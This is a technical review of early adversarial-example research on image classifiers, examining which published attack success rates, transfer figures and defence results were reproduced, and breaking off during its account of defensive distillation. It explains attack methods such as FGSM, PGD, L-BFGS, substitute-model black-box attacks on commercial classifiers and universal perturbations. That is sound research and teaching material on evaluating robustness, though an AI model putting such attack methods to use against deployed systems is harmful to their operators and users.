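# Early adversarial example results: which could be reproduced and which still hold

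## What adversarial examples are and what it means to reproduce a result about them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Most of the early research concerned image classifiers, which give a picture one label from a fixed list. A classifier may label a photograph correctly and then, after a change too faint for a person to see, give it an unrelated label. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, traces the modern form of the attack to 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues and, independently, Biggio and colleagues used a model's gradients to find changes that would cause errors.

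Over the next five years, other groups proposed faster attacks, many defences, and several explanations of why the errors occur. According to NIST, researchers published defences that they had tested against fairly weak attacks, and others then broke them with stronger ones. Some of the published figures were still accurate measurements. Reproducing a number is therefore a separate task from checking whether the conclusion drawn from it is true.

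### Definitions

Let x be an image, stored as a list of pixel values, let y be its correct label, and let c(x) be the label that the classifier returns. An adversarial example is an altered image x + d that meets two conditions:

‖d‖ ≤ ε and c(x + d) ≠ y

The change d is the perturbation, and ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel, so a small L-infinity budget still lets the attacker change every pixel slightly. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The L0 norm is the number of pixels changed, so a small L0 budget lets the attacker change a few pixels completely.

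A small norm is a crude stand-in for "a person would still give this picture the same label". Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that such limits match real attackers poorly, but defend them as a precise test. They argue that a model that fails under a small norm will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model returns any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model returns the wrong label the attacker chose beforehand. Their success rates are therefore not directly comparable.

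Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the model's outputs. One common black-box method is to build adversarial examples against a substitute model and rely on transferability, the tendency of an example made for one model to fool another. NIST also recognises grey-box attacks, in which the attacker has partial knowledge of the model. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a long-standing principle in cryptography.

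Three datasets recur in this literature. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes. ImageNet contains larger photographs, and its usual version has a thousand classes.

### Two attacks worked by hand

The standard attacks use the loss, L(x, y), which is small when the model gives a high probability to the correct label y for an image x. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise it. To choose these adjustments, the attacker uses the gradient ∇L, which gives the rate at which the loss would change as each pixel's value increased.

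Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by the full ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats smaller steps of size α. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued for it as the strongest attack that uses gradients alone:

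xₜ₊₁ = P( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

P is the projection, which sets any pixel outside the budget to the nearest permitted value. PGD often starts at a random point within the budget, and a random restart is a new run from another such point.

Suppose an image has three pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, x = (0.50, 0.20, 0.90), and the loss has an invented gradient of (0.80, −0.30, 0.02) at x. The gradient's signs are (+1, −1, +1), so FGSM with an L-infinity budget of 0.10 gives (0.60, 0.10, 1.00). The third pixel moves as far as the first, although the loss is forty times less sensitive to it. The change measures 0.10 in L-infinity, about 0.17 in L2 and 3 in L0.

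If PGD starts at x with α = 0.04 and the gradient's signs stay the same for two steps, the image reaches (0.58, 0.12, 0.98). Suppose the gradient there is (0.50, 0.20, −0.10), so increasing the second pixel and decreasing the third would now raise the loss. The third step leads to (0.62, 0.16, 0.94). The first pixel may not exceed 0.60, so the projection changes the result to (0.60, 0.16, 0.94). FGSM computes the gradient only once and would have left the second and third pixels at the edge of the budget.

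For a linear model, FGSM's single gradient step finds the most damaging change exactly. For a deep network it only approximates that change, which is why Carlini and colleagues warn against using FGSM as the only test. PGD is usually quick against an undefended network. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) found that a median of three steps was enough to fool an undefended ImageNet network, though some images take thousands. The Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack, which also recurs in this history, searches for the smallest change that causes a chosen error.

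### Re-runs, re-implementations and re-evaluations

People use the same name for quite different ways of checking a published result. A re-run obtains the result again with the authors' own code. A re-implementation uses new code written from the paper's description. A re-evaluation puts the same claim to a stronger or different test. The official terms are little help, because the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) swapped their meanings in 2020, according to its *New Changes to Badging Terminology*. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* now reserves "reproducibility" for a result that an independent group obtains with the authors' materials and "replicability" for one obtained with independently developed materials.

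Shared code makes a large difference to the first two checks. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce 22 highly cited AI studies from 2012, 2014 and 2016, spending at most 40 hours on each. They succeeded, at least in part, with six of the seven studies that had both the original code and data available, and with five of the fifteen that had only data. The sample is small and covers AI in general, but the gap is wide. They graded each experiment as identical, consistent (different numbers, same conclusion) or failed. An experiment could therefore be graded identical even if its conclusion was false.

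An invented defence shows how that can happen. Suppose a network labels 95% of test images correctly, and PGD reduces this to 2%. A defender adds one line of code that replaces the network's output probabilities with a hard maximum, which gives 1 for the top class and 0 for all the others. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, mention this trick as a trivial way to spoil a model's gradients without removing any adversarial examples. A tiny change to one pixel almost never alters the top class, so the output stays the same and the gradient is zero at every pixel. PGD steps according to the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, so it starts at x and returns x unchanged after a thousand steps. The defender reports a robust accuracy (the share of images still classified correctly under attack) of 95%.

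Anyone who re-runs that code will get 95%, with the same result on every image, and a competent re-implementation will give the same accuracy. Yet the added line never changes the top class, so the defended network labels every possible image exactly as the undefended one does. The adversarial examples that PGD found earlier therefore all still work, and they reduce its accuracy to 2%. Researchers call this effect gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients.

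Uesato and colleagues found a comparable gap in a real defence, the high-level guided denoiser of Liao and colleagues, which had won a competition at the NIPS machine-learning conference. The denoiser is a second network that cleans each image before the classifier receives it. Liao and colleagues had built their test attacks against the classifier alone. Under that kind of test, the replication by Uesato and colleagues kept 75% accuracy on ImageNet, with a budget of 2 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. When they ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier together, accuracy fell to 0%. The gap arose because the original attack targeted a different model, not because the defence masked the gradients. An attack that takes account of the particular defence, as theirs did, is called an adaptive attack.

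A fair re-evaluation tests a defence against the attacks its designers claimed it could resist. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a defence claims robustness to L2 changes of at most 1.5, an attack under another norm may be informative but does not break it. They also estimated in 2019 that one paper re-evaluated existing defences for every ten that proposed new ones.

### Why a defence's figure is only an upper bound

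An attack result is a claim that certain inputs exist. If the attacker saves the altered images, anyone with the same model can measure each change, run the image through the model and check the label. The files must keep enough precision, since a format that rounds pixels to 256 levels can erase a very small perturbation. The saved images remain adversarial examples even if a later run of the attack fails.

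A defence result is a claim that no such inputs exist. Doldo and colleagues define true robust accuracy as the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can check them all in general, so researchers run an attack and count the images that survive it. An image that the attack breaks is certainly not robust. An image that survives may be robust, or the attack may have missed. Hence, for any attack whatever:

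true robust accuracy ≤ measured robust accuracy

Uesato and colleagues state the same point in terms of loss. Let L be the highest loss within the budget, averaged over images, and let L̂ be the average loss at the points a given attack finds. They call the difference L − L̂ the model's obscurity to that attack. It is never negative, so the attack can underestimate L but never overestimate it, and the size of the difference cannot be determined from the attack alone. Ordinary test accuracy has no such bias, because a random sample of images can make it either too high or too low.

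There is reason to expect the gap even without masking. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that the usual attacks raise the loss, which is an upper bound on the error rate, and that raising this bound need not raise the error rate itself. With two classes, an attack might lower the probability of the correct label from 0.90 to 0.55. The usual loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, rises from 0.11 to 0.60, but the model still predicts the correct label. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) reports that its new attack often reduced accuracy below what established attacks had found, and that some models that had looked robust were not.

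The gap is sometimes small. Doldo and colleagues report that on ImageNet, plain PGD typically gives a figure within 1% of the one from a set of attacks that needs much more computation, at least for models on a public list of networks trained to be robust. But the measured figure alone can't show whether the gap is one point or ninety.

Some tests can show that a bound is loose. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack had finished. They also recommend trying attacks that use no gradients. These should do worse than PGD, and if they do better, that points to gradient masking. A third test is to enlarge the budget until accuracy collapses. On a 0-to-1 scale, an attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.5 can turn any picture into uniform grey, so no classifier can beat guessing. The hard-maximum defence would still score 95% under PGD at that budget,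 which would show that the bound is loose. Mądry and colleagues used this argument against a 2015 paper by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, which reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7.

A lower bound on accuracy under attack requires a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the label. Such proofs exist for some networks, usually ones that researchers designed with the proof in mind, and they cover only the images tested. Most defences have only an attack-based figure. Carlini and colleagues say that if a later attack lowers that figure from 99% to 80%, for example, authors should cite 80%, because the original result was wrong.

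### What must match before two figures are comparable

Two robust accuracies are comparable only if they were measured with the same model, pixel scale, norm, perturbation budget, attack, number of steps and restarts, and rule for which images count.

Differences in pixel scale cause the most avoidable confusion. Mądry and colleagues set ε to 0.3 on MNIST, where pixels run from 0 to 1, and to 8 on CIFAR-10, where they run from 0 to 255. The CIFAR-10 budget is therefore about a tenth the size of the MNIST one. Goodfellow and colleagues rescaled CIFAR-10 to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so their ε of 0.1 is on neither scale. Their ImageNet ε of 0.007 equals the smallest step of an 8-bit image after the network's own conversion, but it would be nearly two steps on a 0-to-1 scale.

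The same numerical budget also allows different amounts of change under different norms. A change of 0.3 to each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image has an L2 length of 8.4. For comparison, Carlini and colleagues put the median L2 distance from a digit to the nearest image with a different label at less than 9.

The effect of attack strength is visible in a set of tests that Mądry and colleagues ran on one MNIST network, with ε fixed at 0.3:

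| Attack | Steps | Runs from random starts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | – | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

The network is the same in every row, but its error rate more than doubles between FGSM and the strongest PGD. Reproducing a result also requires the same weights, not just the same architecture and training method. When Mądry and colleagues built the attack images on an independently trained copy of this network, the strongest PGD setting left accuracy at 95.7% instead of 89.3%. This is one reason Carlini and colleagues ask authors to release the trained model along with the code.

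The last condition concerns images that the model got wrong before any attack. Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and still labels 450 of those correctly after the attack. Its robust accuracy is 45% of all the images or 50% of those it first got right. The attack's success rate is 55% if the 100 early mistakes count as successes and 50% if they are excluded. Papers count these images differently. Uesato and colleagues obtained a figure for one defence that differed from the published one, and they traced the difference to this choice. They had picked 1,000 images at random, while the published figure came only from images that every member of a fixed group of models classified correctly.

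## The first attacks, 2013 to 2017: success rates and transfer between models

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) claimed that its attack succeeded on every image tried, given full access to the model. It also claimed that many of the resulting images fooled other models, which the attack had never used. Later groups confirmed the first claim with little trouble. The evidence for the second was thin in 2013 and became strong only when attackers began to make larger changes to the images.

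### The L-BFGS attack

The attack starts from an image x, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and a wrong label t that the attacker has chosen. The aim is to find the smallest change d that makes the model return t:

minimise ‖d‖₂ subject to c(x + d) = t, with every pixel of x + d between 0 and 1

For a deep network this is generally too hard to solve exactly, so Szegedy and colleagues solved an easier problem:

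minimise λ‖d‖ + L(x + d, t)

L is now the loss for t, the wrong label chosen by the attacker, so lowering it makes the model more likely to predict t. λ controls how heavily the search penalises changes to the image. A high λ keeps the image so close to x that the model still labels it correctly, while a low λ gets the model to predict t but changes the image more than necessary. Szegedy and colleagues therefore repeated the search with different values of λ. They used box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine that uses recent gradients to estimate a function's curvature and keeps every pixel within its permitted range.

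*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) contains a slip that could mislead anyone who re-implements its attack. It describes a search for the smallest λ, the weight on the size of the change, that produces the target label t. But a smaller λ penalizes changes less, so the smallest change comes from the largest λ that still works. Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the same step as a search for the constant that gives the closest adversarial example, which is presumably what the original code did.

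Szegedy and colleagues ran the attack on several small MNIST classifiers, on the ImageNet network AlexNet, and on a network with about a billion weights that had learned from YouTube images. For each image, they wrote, they had "always managed" to find an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original. Their full measurements cover only MNIST. They reported the distortion, which is the root mean square of the pixel changes:

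distortion = √( (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n )

The table shows the average distortion that reduced each model's accuracy on its training images to 0%. An MNIST image has n = 784 pixels, so multiplying the distortion by √784 = 28 gives the L2 norm.

| Model | Test error before the attack | Distortion | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weight decay 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| Linear, weight decay 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.100 | 2.8 |
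| Linear, weight decay 1 | 20% | 0.140 | 3.9 |
| 100-100-10 network | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.6 |
| 200-200-10 network | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.8 |
| Autoencoder with classifier | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.4 |

The 100-100-10 network has two hidden layers of 100 units each and ten outputs, one per digit. Weight decay is a penalty on large weights during training. An L2 norm of 1.6 is a small change, less than turning three pixels from black to white. The linear model with the heaviest weight decay needed the largest change, but it got a fifth of the test images wrong even without an attack.

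The average distortion for AlexNet was 0.0065 on 64 randomly chosen ImageNet images. If that figure is on a 0-to-1 scale, it is less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

### Later tests of white-box success

Gu and Rigazio re-implemented the attack within about a year in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2014). To save time, they used one value of λ per model instead of searching for the best value for each image, and chose it so that the attack would cause an error rate of at least 99%. Their four MNIST models misclassified between 99.6% and 100% of the altered images. One of the four was a convolutional network, a type that Szegedy and colleagues had not yet measured on MNIST.

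Gu and Rigazio needed larger distortions than those reported in 2013: 0.084 instead of 0.058 for a 100-100-10 network, and 0.087 instead of 0.065 for a 200-200-10 network. Their networks used rectified linear units instead of sigmoid units, and they used a single λ, which changes the easy images more than necessary. Either difference, or both, could explain the larger distortions. Their printed formula for distortion lacks a square root, which is almost certainly a misprint. Taken literally, the formula would make 0.084 equivalent to an L2 norm of about 8, close to the distance between digits with different labels, instead of 2.4.

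Bell (2024) recreated the MNIST table in *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* and got a similar result. L-BFGS produced a mean distortion of 0.089 over 900 adversarial examples against a 200-200-10 network. For VGG16, a larger ImageNet network than AlexNet, the mean over 112 examples was 0.0107. The 2013 distortion figure has therefore been harder to match than the success rate. Neither re-implementation contradicts it, because finding a larger change does not rule out a smaller one.

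Gu and Rigazio also tried to undo the attack. They trained a network called an autoencoder to turn adversarial images back into the originals, and placed it in front of the classifier. It corrected at least 90% of the errors, even on adversarial examples made for other models. They then attacked the autoencoder and classifier as one network. The attack worked again, with an average distortion between 0.038 and 0.051, roughly half of what the classifiers alone had required.

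Other attacks soon replaced L-BFGS, mostly because it was slow. *Robustness to Adversarial Examples through an Ensemble of Specialists* (2017) compared it with FGSM and with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly approximates the model as linear and steps towards the nearest decision boundary. The researchers tuned L-BFGS until their network misclassified every test image it had previously got right, 9,943 from MNIST and 8,152 from CIFAR-10. They described L-BFGS as the method that finds the smallest changes but takes a lot of computation.

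Carlini and Wagner reported better results than earlier attacks for all three norms, L0, L2 and L-infinity. Their attack searches for the smallest change that works, but it doesn't prove that no smaller one exists. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) took ten MNIST images, aimed each at the nine wrong digits, and used the C&W attack to get a first adversarial example. It then used Reluplex, a program that can prove statements about small networks, to look for closer examples until it could prove that none existed. Reluplex ran out of time on some of the 90 cases. The "minimum distortion" of 2013 was likewise the smallest that the search had found, and nobody had proved that it was the true minimum.

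### The transfer figures of 2013

Szegedy and colleagues tested transfer by running the altered training images for each MNIST model through the other five. They concluded that "a relatively large fraction" of adversarial examples would fool networks with different numbers of layers, weight decay or starting weights. The table gives the error rates for the three models with hidden layers, which had made almost no errors on the same images before they were altered.

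| Changes made for | Distortion | Error of 100-100-10 | Error of 200-200-10 | Error of autoencoder model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-100-10 | 0.058 | 100% | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| 200-200-10 | 0.065 | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
| Autoencoder model | 0.086 | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Random noise | 0.3 | 5.0% | 4.3% | 3.1% |

Adversarial examples made for the 100-100-10 network caused 6.6% error on the 200-200-10 network, and those made for the 200-200-10 network caused 20.3% error on the 100-100-10 network. The 6.6% rate is large only in comparison with the effect of random noise, which had to be about five times as strong to cause a similar error rate.

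The linear models gave higher figures, but some of these reflect errors the models already made. The linear model with the heaviest weight decay misclassified 21.2% of the training images before any attack and 21.1% of the adversarial examples made for the 100-100-10 network, so those examples did not transfer to it. Across all thirty pairs of different models, the median error was about 22%. Only three pairs exceeded 50%, and all three paired two linear models with a distortion of at least 0.1.

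A second experiment tested whether transfer depends on shared training data. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained two networks of different sizes on the first half and one on the second, then altered the test images to fool each network in turn. Images altered to fool a network trained on one half caused error rates of 5.1% to 8.2% in networks trained on the other. The networks misclassified about 2% of the unaltered test images, so the attack caused most of those errors, but the effect was small.

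They then enlarged every change to a distortion of 0.1, an L2 norm of 2.8, without altering its direction. Error rates rose to between 22% and 50% when the examples were transferred between networks trained on different halves of the data, and to 96% and 98% between the two networks trained on the same half. Random noise of the same size caused error rates below 3%.

The original claim therefore holds for the direction of the changes but overstates how well the adversarial examples themselves transfer. A search for the smallest change stops just past the first model's decision boundary, so a second model with a slightly different boundary may still classify the image correctly. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that the effectiveness "decreases considerably" across disjoint training sets.

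Anyone repeating the amplified test should use the stated distortion of 0.1 rather than the printed formula. The formula divides each change by its L2 norm and multiplies it by 0.1, which would make the changes much smaller than before amplification. The increase from 0.06 to 0.1 is also about 67%, not the 40% given in the text.

### The FGSM rates of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues made their attack, FGSM, faster by not searching for the smallest change that would cause an error. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, it made a linear softmax classifier misclassify 99.9% of the test images, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The error rate of a simpler model that only had to tell threes from sevens rose from 1.6% to 99%. Goodfellow and colleagues took these results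 as support for their view that networks fail because they behave too linearly.

The attack allowed far larger changes than L-BFGS had needed. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.25 gives an L2 norm of 7, more than four times the 1.6 for L-BFGS on the 100-100-10 network. Goodfellow and colleagues defended the size by arguing that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper, and that people can still read the altered digits easily.

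On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of the test images at ε = 0.1. This is the hardest of their figures to compare with present ones, because the budget applies to their rescaled pixels, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. If the original pixels had a standard deviation of s on a 0-to-1 scale, and the preprocessing stretched every pixel equally, the budget in original units would be:

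0.1 × s / 0.5 = 0.2s

If s was 0.25, the budget would be 0.05, or about 13 on a scale of 0 to 255. If s was 0.20, it would be about 10. Mądry and colleagues later used 8. Even this conversion fails if the preprocessing also mixed the values of different pixels, because an equal limit on every processed value would then not be an equal limit on every original pixel. The 87.15% may be accurate, but it can't be converted exactly to a result at a budget of 8.

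High success rates for FGSM are nonetheless easy to obtain on undefended networks. In the 2017 comparison with L-BFGS and DeepFool, the researchers also tuned FGSM until it fooled the network on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image that the network had classified correctly. This result supports the general finding but not the particular rates, because the researchers chose the perturbation budget to produce complete success.

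### Black-box attacks on commercial services

In 2016 transfer became the basis of an attack on models that the attacker could not inspect. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used only the labels that a remote classifier returned. They began with 100 or so digit images, asked the service to label them, and trained a substitute network on the answers. They then made a new image from each old one:

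x_new = x + s · sign(∇F_y(x))

F_y is the substitute's output for the label y that the service had returned, and s is a step size, usually 0.1. Each new image is shifted in a direction in which the substitute's output changes quickly, so its label reveals more about the decision boundary than a random image's label would. Each round doubled the collection, so 100 starting images led to 800 queries after three rounds and 6,400 after six. Finally, the team ran FGSM on the substitute and sent the resulting images to the service.

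At ε = 0.3, a classifier hosted by MetaMind, an online deep-learning service, misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples. The rate was 78.72% when the researchers started from digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad instead of MNIST images. The substitute models used to craft the examples were only 81.2% and 67% accurate, but the attack needed only a rough match between their decision boundaries and the target's. After 800 queries, with logistic regression as the substitute, Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of the adversarial examples and Google's misclassified 88.94%.

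These results are attacks on commercial classifiers only in a limited sense, though people often describe them that way. Papernot and colleagues had uploaded MNIST to each service and let it train a model automatically. They did not know the model's architecture or weights, but they knew the task and the training data. According to *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), the Google service was the Prediction API, which customers trained on their own data, not the Cloud Vision API, a ready-made classifier that Google had trained on large amounts of its own images. The models were also fairly weak, misclassifying between 5% and 8% of unaltered test digits, while the maxout network of 2014 could get below 1%.

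Transfer rates depended heavily on the perturbation budget, ε. In a test on a local model, 22.35% of the adversarial examples transferred at ε = 0.25 and 85.22% at ε = 0.5. At ε = 0.4, the rate ranged from about 43% to 76%, depending on the substitute's architecture. The budget of 0.3 used for the headline figures corresponds to an L2 norm of up to 8.4 on MNIST, about five times the size of the changes that had transferred poorly in 2013. The team judged that people could still recognise the digits.

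Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, measured transfer more systematically. They split 50,000 MNIST training images into five separate sets and trained one model of each type on each set. With FGSM at ε = 0.3, at least 49% of the adversarial examples for one neural network fooled another. Between logistic regression models, the rate was above 94%. Szegedy and colleagues had found at most 8.2% between networks trained on separate data, so the larger perturbation greatly increased transfer.

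Transfer between different types of model varied more. A decision tree misclassified between 47.20% and 89.29% of the adversarial examples made for other types, and a neural network misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27%. These figures are not fully comparable, because the attack on decision trees made much smaller changes than the other attacks. A vote among five types of model still misclassified 44.14% of the examples made for logistic regression. The paper repeats the Amazon and Google rates from the earlier black-box work to the second decimal place, but this is not independent confirmation, because all three of its authors had also worked on that attack.

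### Transfer on ImageNet

The earlier evidence all came from small images. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) repeated the test on ImageNet with five public networks: three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. It used 100 images that all five networks classified correctly, so that existing mistakes would not count as successful attacks. With so few images, each one changes a success rate by a percentage point.

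Untargeted examples transferred well. When Liu and colleagues optimised the changes against one network, each of the others misclassified between 61% and 95% of the images. The root-mean-square change was about 23 on a scale of 0 to 255, or 0.09 on a 0-to-1 scale, close to the distortion of the amplified MNIST examples. Very small changes, below 2 on the 0-to-255 scale, fooled the network they were made for but transferred poorly. This repeated the 2013 pattern on much larger models. If the AlexNet figure of 0.0065 is on a 0-to-1 scale, the changes that transferred in these tests were about fourteen times as large as those that sufficed with full access.

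By contrast, only 0% to 4% of targeted examples made another network return the attacker's label, although all of them did so on the network they were built for. Larger perturbations did not raise the rate on other networks. A transfer rate therefore means little unless the reader knows whether any wrong label counts or only the attacker's.

Liu and colleagues raised the targeted rate by attacking four networks at once, then tested the images on the fifth. They minimised the loss of the networks' averaged probabilities, reasoning that an image that fools several models is more likely to fool another. The held-out network returned the chosen label for between 11% (GoogLeNet) and 46% (ResNet-50) of the images. The changes to these images were larger, about 30 on the 0-to-255 scale. In the untargeted version, the changes were smaller, about 17, and the held-out network classified at most 6%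 of the images correctly.

Liu and colleagues also sent images to Clarifai.com, a commercial service whose training data, model and list of labels they did not know. This was a harder test than attacking an MNIST model trained on request. Of the targeted examples made with four networks, 76% received labels unrelated to the picture, and 18% received labels close to the attacker's choice. For examples made with VGG-16 alone, the figures were 57% and 2%. Because Clarifai's labels differed from ImageNet's, they had to judge by eye which labels were close.

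Later attacks produced much higher transfer rates, but their averages cover different sets of models, so the differences between them don't measure progress on one task. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019), examples made with four undefended networks fooled eight defences at an average rate of 82%. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) also used four source networks and gives an average above 98.6%, but that average covers seven models, including the four used to make the examples. In the same comparison, one baseline attack averages 94.8% over all seven models but 89.3% over the three not used to make the examples.

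### Universal perturbations and an attempt to reproduce them

Every attack so far computes a new change for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, asked whether one fixed change v could fool a network on most images. They looked for a v that stays within the budget and satisfies

P( c(x + v) ≠ c(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ

where P is the probability over natural images and δ is the share of failures the attacker will accept. The algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of training images. If adding v already changes an image's label, it moves on to the next. Otherwise it uses DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that would push the image over a decision boundary, adds this to v, and brings v back within the budget. It repeats the whole pass until v fools enough of the images.

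"Universal Adversarial Perturbations" (2017) used 10,000 ImageNet training images to compute one perturbation for each network, with an L-infinity budget of 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. Adding these perturbations to the 50,000 validation images, which the algorithm had not seen, changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the predicted labels, depending on the network. This share, called the fooling rate, differs from an error rate because it compares the model's new label with its old one, whether or not the old one was correct.

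Perturbations computed for one network also fooled others, at rates between 39.2% and 74.0%. A perturbation computed from only 500 training images, fewer than one per class, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation images. Many of the altered images received the same few labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called the changes "quasi-imperceptible", and the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) notes that a change of this relative size, about 4% of the image's norm, is often slightly visible.

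Kühne and Tödtli (2020), in *Combining Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, tried to reproduce these rates with their own code, using the original code for details that the original paper left out. They used the same budget, 10,000 training images and the full validation set. The table compares the fooling rates for each perturbation on the network it was made for.

| Network | Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | Kühne and Tödtli |
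|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 94% | 90% |
| GoogLeNet (Inception) | 79% | 82% |
| VGG-16 | 78% | 59% |
| VGG-19 | 78% | 54% |
| ResNet-152 | 84% | 73% |

Four of the five rates were lower, by between 4 and 24 percentage points. Transfer was also weaker, with an average fooling rate of about 39% over the twenty pairs of different networks, compared with 52% in the original. GoogLeNet was again the exception. The new perturbations fooled it 3 to 8 points more often than the old ones, whichever network they came from. Kühne and Tödtli called their reproduction less than satisfactory, but concluded that it broadly confirmed transfer between architectures.

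They suggested several reasons for the gaps. The original paper did not specify the networks' weights, so they downloaded public ones. They stopped after twenty passes through the data, while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had stopped once they reached a chosen fooling rate. They also lacked the resources to check all 1,000 class boundaries for each image, and checking more of them generally raised the fooling rate.

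The printed algorithms also differ. The original projects v back to the nearest point within the budget, which for the L-infinity norm means clipping each pixel separately. Kühne and Tödtli instead describe shrinking the whole perturbation. With a limit of 10, clipping turns the changes (20, 5, −5) into (10, 5, −5), while shrinking turns them into (10, 2.5, −2.5). If their code followed that description, their perturbations used less of the same budget, which could explain part of the shortfall, but not why the GoogLeNet result differed in the opposite direction.

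Universal perturbations exist however these differences are settled. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes a separate method that uses a small number of images to build them from the directions in which a network's internal features react most strongly. The method in *Fast Feature Fool* (2017) was designed to make them without any images from the training distribution. Kühne and Tödtli also borrowed the idea of attacking several networks at once. A perturbation they built by alternating between GoogLeNet and VGG-16 fooled ResNet-152 on 41% of the images, compared with 38% for one built on VGG-16 alone and 16% for one built on GoogLeNet alone.

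## Defensive distillation: a result that was reproduced and then overturned

Defensive distillation is meant to make a network resist adversarial examples by training it in two rounds. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) reported that it cut an attack's success rate on MNIST from 95.89% to 0.45%. Within a year, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner rebuilt the defence and saw the same attack fail. They then made small changes to the attack, and it worked again.

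### Training at a high temperature

The last layer of a classifier, called the softmax, turns the logits Z into probabilities. Defensive distillation adds a temperature T to it:

pᵢ = exp(Zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ / T)

An ordinary network uses T = 1. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together. With two classes and logits of 4 and 0, the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.02 at T = 1, but 0.51 and 0.49 at T = 100.

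Earlier researchers had used distillation to transfer what a large network had learned to a smaller one. Papernot and colleagues kept both networks the same size and proceeded in four steps:

1. Train the first network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as 20 or 100.
2. Run it on every training image at the same temperature and record the probabilities, called soft labels. An untidy 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
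3. Train the second network on these soft labels, again at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature of the second network back to 1 and put it to use.

They expected soft labels to stop the second network from becoming overconfident about ambiguous images. They also showed that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature makes each probability less sensitive to each pixel. They argued that this lower sensitivity would stay in the weights after step 4, but said this needed further formal analysis. This turned out to be the weak point, because a network trained at a high temperature can compensate by making its logits larger.

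### The reported fall in attack success

The test used the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015). Most of that paper's authors also worked on the defence. JSMA changes a few pixels by a large amount. It calculates how each pixel affects the network's output for each class, then looks for the pair of pixels that would do most to raise the output for the target class and lower the others. It changes that pair and repeats the calculation. It uses pairs because few single pixels have both effects.

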